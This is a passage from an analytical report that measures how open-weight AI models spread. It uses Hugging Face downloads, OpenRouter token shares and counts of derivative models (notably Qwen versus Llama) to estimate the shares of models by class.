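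Many people also get a model from someone other than its maker. In Longpre and colleagues' count for the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other makers' models in formats that suit personal computers, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek's and Qwen's accounts combined. A compressed copy counts as the same release, but its downloads go to a different account. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, of which Qwen published 54.

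The cut at ten also leaves out whole releases. Above 250 billion parameters, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder-480B missed the list, so each had at most 3.8 million downloads. Adding all four at that maximum would raise the strict share from 33% to 38%. In the smaller group, the omissions probably make the broad share too high. The 7B version of Llama 2-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, both tools or presumed tools, could have had up to 30.2 million downloads each. Adding both at that maximum would lower the broad share from 59% to 54%.

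Cumulative downloads are still the right kind of figure here, because nobody can recall these models. But they set no firm upper or lower limit on the number of copies. They may overstate it, because one test server can request a model a thousand times and keep at most one copy, or understate it, because a single download can be copied a thousand times.

### Downloads and use

Meta's models look very different in data on use. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many companies, gave Lambert and Brand token counts for each month's ten most-used open models. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Meta model made the monthly top ten. Some people may still have been using Llama through the service.

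Older models stayed popular on Hugging Face. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led its size group in May 2026, almost two years after its release, and Fortune (2026) reports 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026 up to mid-August. Some of those downloads must come from automated systems, but OpenRouter also doesn't record use by people who run an 8-billion-parameter model on their own computer.

The models that replaced Llama there belonged to more than one class. DeepSeek V3 and R1 together reached 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025. Lambert and Brand don't separate the updates of these models, so the figure could mix the original R1 with R1-0528, which belongs to a different class. By January 2026 DeepSeek was down to 31.1%. Xiaomi had 27.2%, thanks to MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released just the month before and which had a far smaller share of downloads.

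Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a source but preferred downloads, because they found that OpenRouter had a limited range of models and users and that its figures were skewed towards models people can't get from another online service. Those are good reasons not to treat OpenRouter's figures as a survey of all use, but the figures do show how quickly people change models when they only have to change the name in a request.

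Open models have since become more prominent on the service. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests. Mozilla's ranking includes closed models, so it isn't a direct continuation of Lambert and Brand's series.

### Derivatives and very small models

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on its site, with people adding 180 to 210 more a day. Constellation Research quotes the report as saying that this total was 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, which implies about 32,000 Llama repositories. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

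The fall edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November. According to a Chinese news account of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives. That fits the summer's pace of 200 a day, which would add about 18,000 in three months. Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August, nearly twice Hugging Face's figure at the time.

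The parent model matters more when so many files share it. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. They excluded conversions such as GGUF files, so the derivatives they counted are mostly models that somebody trained further.

Every derivative of a Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 chat model inherits the agentic class under the broad rule, but under the other two rules its class may depend on what the uploader wrote about the new training. A regulator would therefore have to read tens of thousands of model cards. Many might not be worth reading, because 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to The AI Wire's summary of the summer report.

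In the same summary, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. These figures cover every kind of model, and the most popular small ones are often not chat models. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than twice the total for all ten models in the 7-to-9-billion group since their release. It is an embedding model, like Clipstral, so it counts as a tool under every rule.

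Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models, which makes sense in a study of language models. If they had included them, the agentic share of downloads would be far lower under every rule and would change slowly. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models in the summer report dated from 2022 and none from 2026, so new agents could make up most of a year's releases and still barely affect a total that includes downloads from every year.
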